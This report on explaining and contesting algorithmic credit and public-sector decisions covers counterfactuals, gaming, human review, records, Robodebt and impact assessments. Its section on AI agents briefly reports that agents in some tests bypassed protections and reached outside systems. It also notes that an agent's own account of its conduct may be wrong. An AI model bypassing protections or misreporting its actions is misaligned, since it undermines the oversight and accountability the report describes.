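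The bad letter lists factors without ranking them or saying whether each one helped or hurt the application, so an applicant might guess that the missed payment was decisive. In the good letter, the lender names the comparison group and says that removing the missed payment would not have changed the decision.

"You are welcome to apply again" doesn't tell a refused applicant how to succeed next time. The good letter gives a date and an income, both of which the lender has run through the model. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes a counterfactual from a contrastive explanation, which clarifies the difference between two outcomes. The distinction is less clear when the only outcomes are yes and no, but the good letter uses both. The comparison with approved customers explains this refusal, and the income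 figures help with the next application.

Finally, the bad letter doesn't name anyone to contact. The ICO's draft requires organisations to tell people how to challenge a decision, and recommends doing so when they announce the decision.

### Improving the next result or challenging this one

The figure of £49,800 is useful to an applicant who hopes for a raise, but it provides almost no evidence that the lender should have approved the loan already.

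In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) explain why one counterfactual rarely serves both recourse and contestation. Recourse, which is advice on getting a better result next time, assumes that the decision was sound and that both sides are cooperating. Someone contesting a decision suspects it was wrong, and the organisation may not want them to find out. The person contesting needs information strong enough to trigger a review, even if it would not win the case on its own.

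One of their examples is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests for low-skilled service jobs. He would have wanted to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. But more work experience might also have got him one, and an employer free to choose which explanation to give would have good reason to mention only the experience. Software that searches for changes people can make tends to omit the counterfactuals needed to challenge a decision, because people can't readily change their race or age.

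Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but invite a white man with the same CV. If each characteristic has one alternative value, the number of combinations to check is

2^k − 1

where k is the number of characteristics. Two characteristics need three checks and five need 31.

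A relevant counterfactual also helps only those who recognise its significance. In another example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but it would have predicted a lower risk if he ate meat. This is reasonable for most vegans, whose diets tend to contain less iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a condition that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. He needs to know a fair amount about nutrition and his illness to make that argument.

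Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find factual mistakes. If a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly, she will discover the error only if her counterfactual happens to mention the ratio. Huang and Grote would have the bank show her its record and ask her whether it is correct.

For other kinds of challenge, their main remedy is to let people run a limited number of their own queries on the model. Suppose the refused applicant believes the missed payment was the bank's error. They also gave the date of their latest tenancy agreement on the form, although they have lived at their address for five years.

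| Question to the model | Score | Repayment probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if I had missed no payments? | 0.9 | 0.71 | Refused |
| What if I had lived there for five years? | 0.6 | 0.65 | Refused |
| What if both were true? | 1.5 | 0.82 | Approved |

Either correction alone would seem pointless, but the applicant learns from the third question that it is worth finding proof of both. The counterfactual the lender chose would probably never have revealed this.

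But people may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote suggest giving them background information in a model card, a short document on how a model performs and what choices its designers made. They would extend the card to include the inputs that matter most on average. They also propose caseworkers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge, who would help people as a doctor helps a patient work out which habits might be causing a headache. A caseworker could have told Behm to ask about the personality test.

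Their argument against relying on a single counterfactual is convincing. Their case for the remedies is more tentative because they offer no trial showing that people with ten questions and a caseworker find more mistakes. They acknowledge the expense but don't say how much would be acceptable. A small lender could try a cheaper version in which the review team runs an applicant's questions through the model during a phone call. This would work only if the team ran the applicant's own questions rather than ones that suited the lender.

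### Gaming

Organisations often object that people who know the rules will exploit them. New York City's education officials, for example, have used this argument, along with trade secrecy, to justify keeping details of their school admissions lottery from parents. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that disclosure seriously increases the risk of harmful gaming only when four conditions all hold:

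- the system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the organisation really wants to know;
- the disclosure concerns something people can change enough to improve their chances;
- making the change is worth the cost to them;
- the change improves their result without making them any more deserving of it.

By this test, the lender's letter creates little risk. Time at an address is an imperfect sign of reliability, but most people wouldn't stay put for years just to get a loan. An applicant who starts paying bills on time has usually become a better borrower. Lying about income is a danger, but it existed before the letter, and the lender can ask for payslips.

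Telling people how a model makes decisions can make it less accurate, because they can change their behaviour to get the result they want. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya, where some lenders score applicants by how they use their phones. The researchers' app recorded phone use and offered people up to 1,000 shillings if they could make it guess, for instance, that they had a high income. When participants learned the decision rule, the predictive performance of standard models fell by an average of 23%.

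The researchers' reply was to build a model that expects manipulation. In a simplified version with one input, a person gains β for each unit by which they shift their behaviour, and a shift of s costs them ½cs². They do best by choosing

s = β / c

where β is the model's weight on that behaviour and c measures how hard it is to change. A designer can therefore reduce gaming by putting less weight on behaviour that is cheap to fake. Participants found outgoing texts easy to manipulate, incoming messages harder, and the variation in the length of their calls harder than the average. With a model that took these costs into account, disclosure reduced performance by only about 8%. The participants were chasing small rewards and not loans, so a real lender's losses could be larger or smaller.

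Secrecy has drawbacks too, because borrowers learn rules by trial and error. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, keeping the rule secret and periodically retraining the model sometimes worked badly. Cofone and Strandburg warn that an organisation may also cite gaming to hide a poor system. They would have organisations disclose what outsiders cannot manipulate, such as the objectives and the nature of the training data, and show any exploitable details to an auditor. In *Benefits and risks*, the ICO sees relatively few risks outside areas such as fraud detection, and notes that explanations often help people make legitimate changes.

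### Personal data and copied models

The lender cannot fully answer the applicant who asked about a colleague without revealing the colleague's payment record. The ICO identifies this risk in rationale, fairness and data explanations, particularly when an organisation describes how it treated similar people or when the input data concern more than one person. A lender can avoid most of the risk by comparing applicants with averages for large groups. The ICO advises organisations to assess the remaining risk in a data protection impact assessment, a structured review of the risks to people's data, and to record why the chosen level of detail is safe.

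Counterfactuals can also give away the model. The invented lender approves an application when

0.05 × income + 0.20 × years − 0.9 × missed ≥ 2.886

An exact counterfactual at the pass mark makes the two sides of the rule equal, and three suitably different ones are enough to work out the whole rule. Three refused applicants could do this by comparing their letters, apart from small rounding errors. More complicated models would take many more answers, but people could get them by asking repeatedly. Huang and Grote accept that outsiders could use such answers to reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information. They reply that privacy protections for counterfactuals exist but depend on limiting the number of questions, which also makes a challenger less likely to find evidence.

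The limit on questions should therefore depend on the stakes. A lender could allow more questions about a mortgage than about a store card, and answer "approved" or "refused" instead of giving exact probabilities. Copying the lender's rule also does it limited harm, because the rule reflects its own borrowers and the risk it will accept. In most cases, the ICO doesn't expect the explanations it recommends to reveal source code or algorithmic trade secrets.

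### Overload and false reassurance

Extra information can make people worse at understanding a system. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), participants predicted the moves of a game-playing AI. At three of the decision points, the control group predicted best and those who had received every kind of explanation predicted worst. One participant with all the explanations found it "confusing all around". Layering is a reasonable answer to this problem, but it doesn't solve the problem that Belton and colleagues found.

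The participants judged five credit decisions, three of which were wrongful refusals, and earned money for correct answers. One group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, with sources and the averages for past applicants. Another saw only the factors the algorithm considered, with their sources and averages, how much each one mattered and in which direction. A further group saw this second explanation plus the exact decision rule. The table shows the share of people in each group who judged correctly.

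| Decision | List of available data | Combined explanation | Combined explanation plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Refusal due to a wrong fact | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Refusal that relied on one factor | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | 36% | 31% |

People who knew the rule were much less likely to object when the rule was bad. In one case, the algorithm had refused someone with an income of £180,000 solely because of a debt collection account. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule and stopped asking whether the rule made sense. Participants with only the list of data accepted the correct refusal just as often, so they were not simply challenging every decision. Yet they were the least confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, at 72%, compared with about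 76% in the two groups with combined explanations.

This result is a warning about the good letter, which gives reasons and nearly states a rule. It also weakens the ICO's suggestion that organisations can answer distrust with explanations that reassure people about safety and fairness, because people may feel reassured when they ought to object. The experiment is limited because its participants judged imaginary applications, and someone who has just been refused a loan may be more suspicious. The researchers also used their own simplified model to decide which refusals were wrong.

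A lender that must give applicants its reasons can still make the rule itself easier to question. The good letter states what the model did not consider, because participants had most trouble noticing that an algorithm had ignored something relevant. It also invites applicants to challenge the use of any fact, as well as its accuracy. The lender could end the letter by asking, "Is there anything about your finances that would lead a sensible person to a different decision?"

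## Assigning responsibility, human review and records

An applicant who answers the question at the end of that letter needs someone at the lender with the power to act on the reply to read it. Under the British principle "be accountable", the lender should appoint that person and be answerable to somebody if that person does nothing.

### Why an explanation alone holds nobody to account

Companies often call themselves accountable when they mean that they are conscientious. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a standard for judging how organisations behave, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which others can call them to account. Auditors can check the mechanism much more easily than the virtue.

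*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum, which can be a manager, a journalist, a court or a parliament, can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

By this definition, even the good refusal letter doesn't make the lender accountable. It explains the decision, and the applicant can ask questions, but the applicant's opinion of the answers doesn't bind the lender. If the review team rejects every challenge and nobody checks its work, the lender faces no consequences. Bovens regards the possibility of consequences as the difference between accountability and merely providing information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get results, sometimes through a parliament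 that acts on their findings.

The lender's applicants therefore need a way to reach someone with power over the lender. In the UK, a refused borrower can complain to the ICO or to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a firm to pay compensation. Inside the company, a risk committee that sees the review team's figures can order changes to the model. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey of accountability research, reports four remedies: putting the mistake right, compensating the person, punishing those responsible and making sure it doesn't happen again. A refused applicant mostly wants the mistake put right, but later applicants benefit only if the lender also keeps it from happening again.

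Bovens also excludes consultation from accountability, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done. A lender that interviewed refused applicants before designing its letters would still have to answer for the letters it sent.

Cranefield and Oren cite James March and Johan Olsen's warning that people become more cautious when they expect to be held accountable. If a loan officer has to justify exceptions but not refusals, she will probably stop making exceptions. The lender can reduce this risk by asking for reasons in both cases.

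### Seeing inside a system and governing it

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford dispute the idea that seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it. Disclosure achieves little if those who see a problem have no power to fix it. An organisation can also publish so much that readers miss what matters, and a system may change before anyone finishes examining it.

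They also argue that the code is only part of a system that includes the people who chose the data, the staff who act on the output and the institution's rules. If the lender published its formula, a tenant would see that each year at an address adds 0.20 to the score. But the tenant could not make the lender drop that rule, or learn from the formula whether loan officers ever depart from it.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls transparency a prerequisite for accountability in public services, but cites Ananny and Crawford on how hard it is to say what would be meaningful to the general public. Bovens takes a similar view of transparency, since a court or an auditor needs information before it can judge. Transparency is most useful when the lender knows who will use the information and what they can do with it.

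### Dividing up the responsibility

The ICO wants organisations to say who is accountable at each stage, from defining what the system should achieve to giving people explanations. At the lender, the head of lending might be accountable for the pass mark, the developers for the weights and the compliance team for the letters. One person, perhaps the head of credit risk, should be responsible for explainability as a whole. That person needs the power to delay a launch or withdraw the model, or they will be blamed for choices they could not prevent.

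The human contact for applicants should be able to contact this owner directly. If 30 people in a month say that the same credit agency wrongly recorded a missed payment for them, a reviewer can correct the 30 files, but the owner can stop using the agency's data until the agency fixes the problem.

When the lender buys its model, each company can blame the other. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its 2026 report on recruitment, describes how this happens. Many suppliers had not designed or marketed their candidate scores for making decisions, but employers were using them that way. The contract should therefore state which uses the supplier supports, and divide the other duties according to who can carry them out:

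- The supplier provides reasons for individual outputs, shares its test results, gives notice before it changes the model and keeps old versions so that the lender can rerun them.
- The lender tests the model on its own applicants, sets the pass mark, writes the letters, trains its staff and reviews disputed decisions.

Suppliers may object that some of this information is confidential. *Public Sector* (Murray, 2025), a British minister's answer to Parliament, says that companies selling algorithmic tools to government must supply enough information for the department's public record, with exemptions for commercial sensitivity. A private lender should settle any such exemptions before signing a contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

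### A record that can reproduce the refusal

Before launch, the lender should record which models it compared and how accurate they were, why it chose its method of explanation, who objected and who approved the result. The date matters because reasons written after a complaint tend to fit the complaint. The lender then needs a separate record of each decision. For the refused loan, it could contain these fields:

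| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Application number, with the date and time of the decision |
| Notice | The wording about AI on the application form that day |
| Inputs | Income 40, years 2, missed 1, exactly as they reached the model |
| Sources | The application form, and the credit agency's report with its date |
| Model | Version number, constant (−1.5) and weights (0.05, 0.20 and −0.9) |
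| Checks before scoring | Payment history found, so the model could score the application |
| Output | Score 0, probability 0.50 |
| Rule | Pass mark 0.80, with the name of the manager who approved it |
| Human involvement | None |
| Explanation | Compared with approved applicants: income −1.00, missed payment −0.81, years −0.80 |
| Advice tested | No missed payments and an income of £49,800: approved |
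| Letter | The full text and the date the lender sent it |
| Review | Any request, new evidence, the reviewer's name, the result and the reasons |
| Responsibility | The model's owner, and the date for deleting the record |

An auditor can test the record by trying to repeat the decision without help from the staff. If she gets a score of 0 and the same three contributions, the record is good enough. If someone has overwritten the applicant's income with a corrected figure, she will get a different score and won't know why. Staff should therefore add corrections as new entries and leave the originals unchanged.

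Data protection law does not let organisations keep personal data longer than they need it, but early deletion can destroy the evidence for a complaint. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to keep most consumer applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant. The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which seems short for someone who discovers a discriminatory pattern a year later. A lender should keep each record until the last date on which the applicant could bring a claim.

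### Model cards and public registers

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. In a card, developers state what the model is for, which uses they advise against, what data they used and how well the model performs for different groups. The lender's card could include a warning that the model should not be used to score people with no payment history. A loan officer could use the card to decide when to distrust a score, but it contains no information about individual applicants.

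*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites researchers who warn that standard forms can reduce questions of fairness to technical performance. A form might report equal error rates for tenants and homeowners without any discussion of whether time at an address should count.

Some governments also publish registers of the systems they use. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which dates from November 2021, gives public bodies a template for describing how and why they use an algorithmic tool. Each record has a short summary and a more detailed section on how the tool works, who oversees it and what its effects may be. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets public bodies withhold details that could, for example, endanger safety or help people game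 the process.

The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old. By November 2025 there were more than 100, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). *Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 article on the OECD's website, gives a total of 125.

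According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025. This leaves out newer tools, tools a department had overlooked, and arm's-length bodies (public agencies that operate at some distance from ministers). Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from the 125 records, because the government doesn't know how many tools it has. Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, told Parliament that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in use. In an answer the previous November, he had put the number of published records at "over 36", when there were about three times that many.

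Murray also said that the standard is government policy, not law. A team that wants money for a tool within the standard's scope must first commit to publishing a record, but this doesn't guarantee that it will publish one. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, found that no regulator reviews the British records and that bodies face no penalties for failing to keep them up to date.

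Pi and colleagues compare this with China's system, in which companies must register certain public-facing AI services and can't launch them if they don't comply. Chinese regulators receive detailed security assessments, but the public sees only brief summaries. In Bovens's terms, China has a forum with great power and little openness, while the British register informs readers who have almost no power. The Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* reports that members of the public who advised on the British standard wanted specialists to scrutinise the records for them. The register's usefulness therefore depends heavily on whether journalists and campaigners read it.

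Das and Guha compared 8,368 register records covering 72 countries. The registers rarely had fields for appeals, risks, legal basis or external evaluation, and agencies often left fields blank. Someone could learn from such a register that a system exists, but would usually have to look elsewhere for a way to challenge it.

### What makes human review meaningful

A lender can give applicants a right to human review that has no effect on its decisions. The ICO's test is whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A system's designers do not count as reviewers, because they finish their work before anyone applies.

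Reviewers need the authority to change decisions in practice as well as on paper. If the loan officer needs her manager's signature to reverse a refusal but not to confirm one, most refusals will stand. She also needs information that the model didn't have, such as a letter from the hospital, because with only a score of 0.50 she can do little except repeat it. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that the ICO, in its draft guidance, expects reviewers to be trained to understand a system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.

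The time available for review is easier to measure. The ICO describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. A manager who spent five minutes on each application would need 833 hours, or about 24 weeks of full-time work. If she had one week, she could spend less than 13 seconds on each.

The organisation should also track how often reviewers change a decision:

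reversal rate = decisions changed ÷ decisions reviewed

The right reversal rate depends on the model, since a good model needs fewer reversals than a bad one. But 400 reviews without a reversal would be suspicious. If each review had even a 2% chance of leading to one, the probability of that result would be 0.98^400, or about 0.0003. A high rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful, because careless reviewers can reverse good decisions too. To check, the lender could slip in some test files with known mistakes, such as a mistyped income, and count how many the reviewers catch. People also tend to follow a machine's advice, a difficulty that experiments have studied directly.

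### Token review in recruitment

The ICO also looked at human review in *Recruitment rewired*, its March 2026 study of more than 30 employers, which draws on conversations between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the ICO, many of the employers were probably making solely automated decisions. Most thought their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward.

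In one of the ICO's case studies, software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards these rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button to reject the candidates.

Only successful candidates in such a process get a human decision, although rejected candidates need one most. Employers who wrongly believed that they were not making automated decisions also had not set up the safeguards the law requires for such decisions, although the ICO's *Key findings* notes that many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection.

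The ICO does not say how many employers failed its test, and it did not study what happened to candidates. The employers volunteered, and the ICO did not audit them. Volunteers are probably more confident in their practices than employers who stayed away, so the problem may be worse elsewhere. The report also gives good reason to distrust surveys in which companies describe their own oversight, since the manager in the case study could truthfully have said that she checked the AI's outputs. In one such survey, cited by the ICO, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight.

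Employers can either review every candidate properly or admit that the software decides and apply the safeguards. For 10,000 applications, the second option seems more honest. If 5% of candidates asked for a review and each review took five minutes, the manager would need about 42 hours. Candidates who didn't ask would get no human review, but they would at least know that.

### Robodebt

The central calculation in Australia's Robodebt scheme was simple division, and the scheme used no machine learning. From 2015, the department that ran the welfare agency Centrelink compared the earnings people had reported with annual figures from the tax office. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but if someone did not supply payslips, the software could spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the result.

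Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. If, in a simplified version of the rules, benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400, the software calculates an overpayment of

0.5 × (1,000 − 400) × 13 = A$3,900

She was entitled to every payment, and now has to prove it.

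Before the scheme, staff had investigated such differences, contacting employers if necessary. Under it, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The first letters omitted the phone number of the team handling the cases.

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaging alone, but the proposal that went to the cabinet said no new legislation was needed. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that one of these debts had no legal basis. He reached the same conclusion in later cases. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal and kept raising debts this way. It did not concede the point until November 2019, after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court.

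By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving a settlement. A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

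The scheme lacked several of the steps described above. Nobody with the power to stop it took responsibility for whether the calculation was lawful. Recipients had no proper human contact at first, and staff did not have to check a debt before the department demanded payment. The department lacked the evidence to support many of its decisions because it had no record of what people had earned each fortnight and left them to find that evidence.

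*Designing transparency for government AI* includes Robodebt among cases that opacity made worse. That is true of the letters, which did not make the averaging clear. But Carney understood the formula in 2017. He could question the department and rule on one debt at a time, but nothing required the department to apply his reasoning to everyone else. Better records would not have been enough either, because officials had a written legal warning and went ahead. The scheme needed a forum outside the department that could see the pattern and halt it. The royal commission recommended a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions.

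Since February 2025, Australian government agencies have had to publish statements on their use of AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are hard to find or uninformative. A formula that averages income, like Robodebt's, would probably not count as AI. The British standard also covers simple rule-based tools, so it is a better model for catching systems like Robodebt.

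### Accountability for AI agents

Unlike Robodebt, which repeated one calculation that people had specified in advance, an AI agent is software that chooses its own steps towards a goal, so it can do things nobody specified. The invented lender might use an agent to gather applicants' documents, and the credit agency might use another to answer the lender's requests. If an applicant disputes the missed payment, somebody has to find out where the mistake originated.

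Cranefield and Oren propose building agents that can take part in accountability themselves. Such an agent would recognize when it might have to answer for its work, keep the information it would need to do so, and be able to demand an account from another agent. The lender's agent might ask for the evidence behind the missed payment, question the reply and reject the record if the agency's agent could not support it. The agency's agent could point to circumstances outside its control, or receive instructions to do the job differently next time.

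This could correct some errors before an applicant saw them. However, it is a research agenda, and its weak point is how to impose consequences on an agent. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it could face sanctions, but an agent built on a language model may not respond to the threat of a sanction in that way. Taking away its access to customer files would work regardless of how it responded to threats, but the agent could not compensate an applicant. Its account of its own conduct may also be wrong, like the written reasons of other language models, so the lender should log its actions separately.

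The ICO holds organisations responsible for compliance even when their AI agents act autonomously. *ICO secures data protection changes from 10 AI developers, turns to agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said in October 2026 that agents' autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence, which closed in November.

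A lender that uses AI agents should give each one a named human owner and only the permissions it needs. It should log the agent's instructions, the data it opened, the messages it sent and any staff approvals. If the agent emails an applicant's payslips to the wrong company, the lender will have to explain why the agent was able to send them.

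## Assessing and reporting effects on individuals and society

A lender could log every decision and answer every complaint without finding out that its model rejects most young applicants, because each applicant sees only their own refusal. Organisations that follow the British principle "reflect on impacts" look for such effects and tell people what they find.

### What organisations should reflect on

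Besides autonomy and privacy, the ICO wants organisations to consider people's physical, emotional and mental integrity, their freedom to follow their own plans and their ability to contribute to their communities. A loan model can affect most of these. A tenant who knows about the address points, for example, might turn down a better job in another city because she would lose those points by moving.

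To support the wellbeing of wider society, the ICO wants organisations to take all opinions seriously and to use AI to support equal treatment under the law. If one lender marks down applicants who change address often, the harm to society may be small, but if most lenders did so, these applicants would struggle to borrow anywhere.

The ICO's guidance on explanation covers effects on individuals and society because nobody can hold an AI system accountable for its judgements. The people who chose to use the system therefore have to explain that choice, including its purpose and the harm they foresaw. A good refusal letter explains the model's decision to a loan applicant, but it doesn't explain why the lender uses a model to make that decision.

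However, the ICO assumes the outcome of the assessment when it says that reflecting on impacts helps an organisation explain that its use of AI "will not harm or impair" people's wellbeing. Its more practical instruction, to tell people which impacts the organisation identified and how far it has reduced them, is better because it allows a lender, for example, to admit that some harm remains.

### Whether this still counts as explanation

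A critic could object that an explanation is an account of why something happened, whereas human flourishing and the interests of future generations belong to ethics. If "explanation" covers everything an organisation ought to think about, engineers can no longer tell from the word what to build. Such a broad definition would also let a company send loan applicants a paragraph about the social benefits of faster lending instead of the reasons for its decisions.

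Defenders of the British approach can reply that assessing an impact and explaining it are separate tasks. Whether the address points are fair is an ethical question, but telling applicants how the points affect people like them, and why the lender kept the points, is an explanation. Someone who wants to contest the rule needs that explanation, and an account of a single decision cannot provide it.

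The reply works for effects on the people a system makes decisions about. It is much weaker for the most remote effects on the ICO's list, such as those on the biosphere, because a refused borrower has no special claim to hear about them. A sensible limit would be to explain an impact to applicants if it could give them a reason to object to the system or one of its rules. The lender may have a duty to tell the public about other effects, but it doesn't need to call that an explanation of a decision.

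### Assessing the loan model

The assessment starts with the system's purpose. The Government of the Netherlands' *AI Impact Assessment* (2023) puts purpose and expected effects in its first part, so that an organisation can show it discussed whether using the system was desirable. "Making lending more efficient" is too vague for that discussion. "Deciding within a minute, without refusing more creditworthy people than our loan officers do" is better, because the lender could find out if the system failed to achieve it.

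Next, the team goes through the inputs and asks whom each one might disadvantage. Awarding points for years at an address could disadvantage young people, tenants, recent migrants and anyone who has just left a violent partner. The quarterly comparison of men and women mentioned in the good letter would probably miss all of these groups.

The team should then consult some of the people on its list while it can still change the model. An adviser at a tenants' charity could explain that many people move because their landlord has sold the property, which is unrelated to whether they pay their bills. The lender should record the concerns people raised and what it changed or declined to change in response.

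The next step is to estimate the harm to each group, and for this the lender needs figures. Suppose it takes only applicants who earn £40,000 and have missed no payments. Their scores can differ only because of their time at an address, and the model approves them if

years ≥ (2.886 − 0.05 × 40) / 0.20 = 4.43

or about four years and five months. The lender counts the approvals:

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
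|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| 30 and over | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Moved to the UK one to four years ago (also counted above) | 60 | 0 | 0% |

No recent migrant at this income can get a loan, however reliably they pay, because none of them can have lived at a British address for long enough. An analyst could work that out from the formula alone, but not the 25% for young applicants, which depends on how often young people move.

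An explanation of a single case would not reveal either figure. A 26-year-old and a 50-year-old who have each lived at their address for two years would receive the same letter, saying they needed about two and a half more years there. Both letters would be faithful, and if the younger applicant asked whether an older person with identical details would have got the loan, the lender could truthfully say no.

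### Deciding whether the difference is justified

A gap in approval rates doesn't prove that a rule is unfair, because the groups might differ in how often they repay. The lender can check this with

false refusal rate = creditworthy applicants refused ÷ all creditworthy applicants

Here "creditworthy" means that the person would have repaid. The lender can't observe this for people it refused, so it has to make an estimate, perhaps from records of loans it made before it adopted the model. Suppose it estimates from those records that 88% of the younger applicants and 75% of the older applicants it now refuses would repay, compared with 90% of everyone it approves.

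Of the 150 younger applicants it refused, 132 would have repaid, as would 45 of the 50 it approved. The false refusal rate is 132 ÷ 177, or about 75%, compared with 90 ÷ 342, or about 26%, for older applicants. A short stay at an address is a sign of risk among older applicants but a poor one among younger applicants, who often move for ordinary reasons. The estimate is rough because loan officers had chosen the earlier borrowers. The lender could improve it by approving a small random sample of applicants who would otherwise just miss the pass mark.

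The lender could drop the address points and refit the model. On these figures, 519 of the 600 applicants (86.5%) would repay, so a model without the address would probably approve all of them. The lender would make 270 more loans, and about 222 of those borrowers (82%) would repay. This is just above the lender's pass mark of 80%, but losses per loan would rise. Dropping the points only for people under 30 would limit those losses, but treating people differently because of their age would need its own legal justification.

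The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute divide fairness into four parts. The data should represent the people affected, the model should not rely on unjustifiable inputs or hidden proxies, its outcomes should not be discriminatory, and staff should know how to use it without bias. They suggest that an organisation demonstrate fairness by showing either that different groups receive similar outcomes or that protected characteristics, such as ethnicity, played no part in the results. The loan model passes the second test but badly fails the first. The lender should commit to a definition of fairness before it sees the results, because an organisation that chooses a test afterwards will choose one it passes.

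A lender may lack the data to assess how its decisions affect different groups. Lenders know applicants' ages but often don't record their ethnicity or when they arrived in the country, and collecting this information creates privacy risks. A voluntary survey, kept separate from the lending decision, would be one way to collect it while limiting those risks.

Finally, the lender records what it decided, sets a date for repeating the figures and publishes the result. AlgorithmWatch CH's *Using AI responsibly* recommends that public bodies include the results of impact assessments in a public register. A private lender could put this on its website, with a link from the refusal letter:

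> Our model gives applicants points for how long they have lived at an address. Among applicants who earned £40,000 and had missed no payments, we approved 25% of those under 30 and 70% of those aged 30 or over. We approved nobody who had moved to the UK in the past four years. We now think the address points are a poor guide for younger applicants, and we will stop using them on 1 March. If we refused you before then, you can ask us to score your application again.

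This is a group-level fairness and impact explanation. It would also give the 26-year-old a much stronger argument than the counterfactual in her letter does.

### Three kinds of impact assessment

The law may require organisations to do some of this work. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk, explicitly including extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions. Article 27 of the EU AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which deployers will have to complete from December 2027. Canada has required its federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment since 2019–20.

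| | DPIA | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Canada's AIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who completes it | Any organisation planning a high-risk use of personal data | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies using high-risk AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Federal departments that automate all or part of an administrative decision |
| What it covers | Purpose, necessity, proportionality, risks to people's rights and planned safeguards | Groups likely to be affected, specific harms, human oversight and complaint procedures | Scored questions on the project, system, algorithm, decision, impact and data, and on safeguards |
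| Consultation | With affected people or their representatives, "where appropriate" | The article doesn't require it | Departments report whom they consulted and can earn points for it |
| Who sees it | The regulator, if a high risk remains | The supervising authority; public bodies also publish a summary | Anyone |
| Effect on explanations | None directly | None directly | The score determines which explanation people are owed |

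The British lender needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). If it also lends in Ireland, it will need a fundamental rights assessment for those loans, which can build on the DPIA. Either document could cover the address points, since both concern people's rights in general, not only their privacy. But the lender does not have to publish either, so a refused applicant would probably never learn what the lender had foreseen.

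### How Canada's score determines the explanation

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its version of May 2026, contains 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department adds up its risk points to get a raw score. If it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 or more, it deducts 15% from the raw score. It then calculates

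score percentage = current score ÷ 169 × 100

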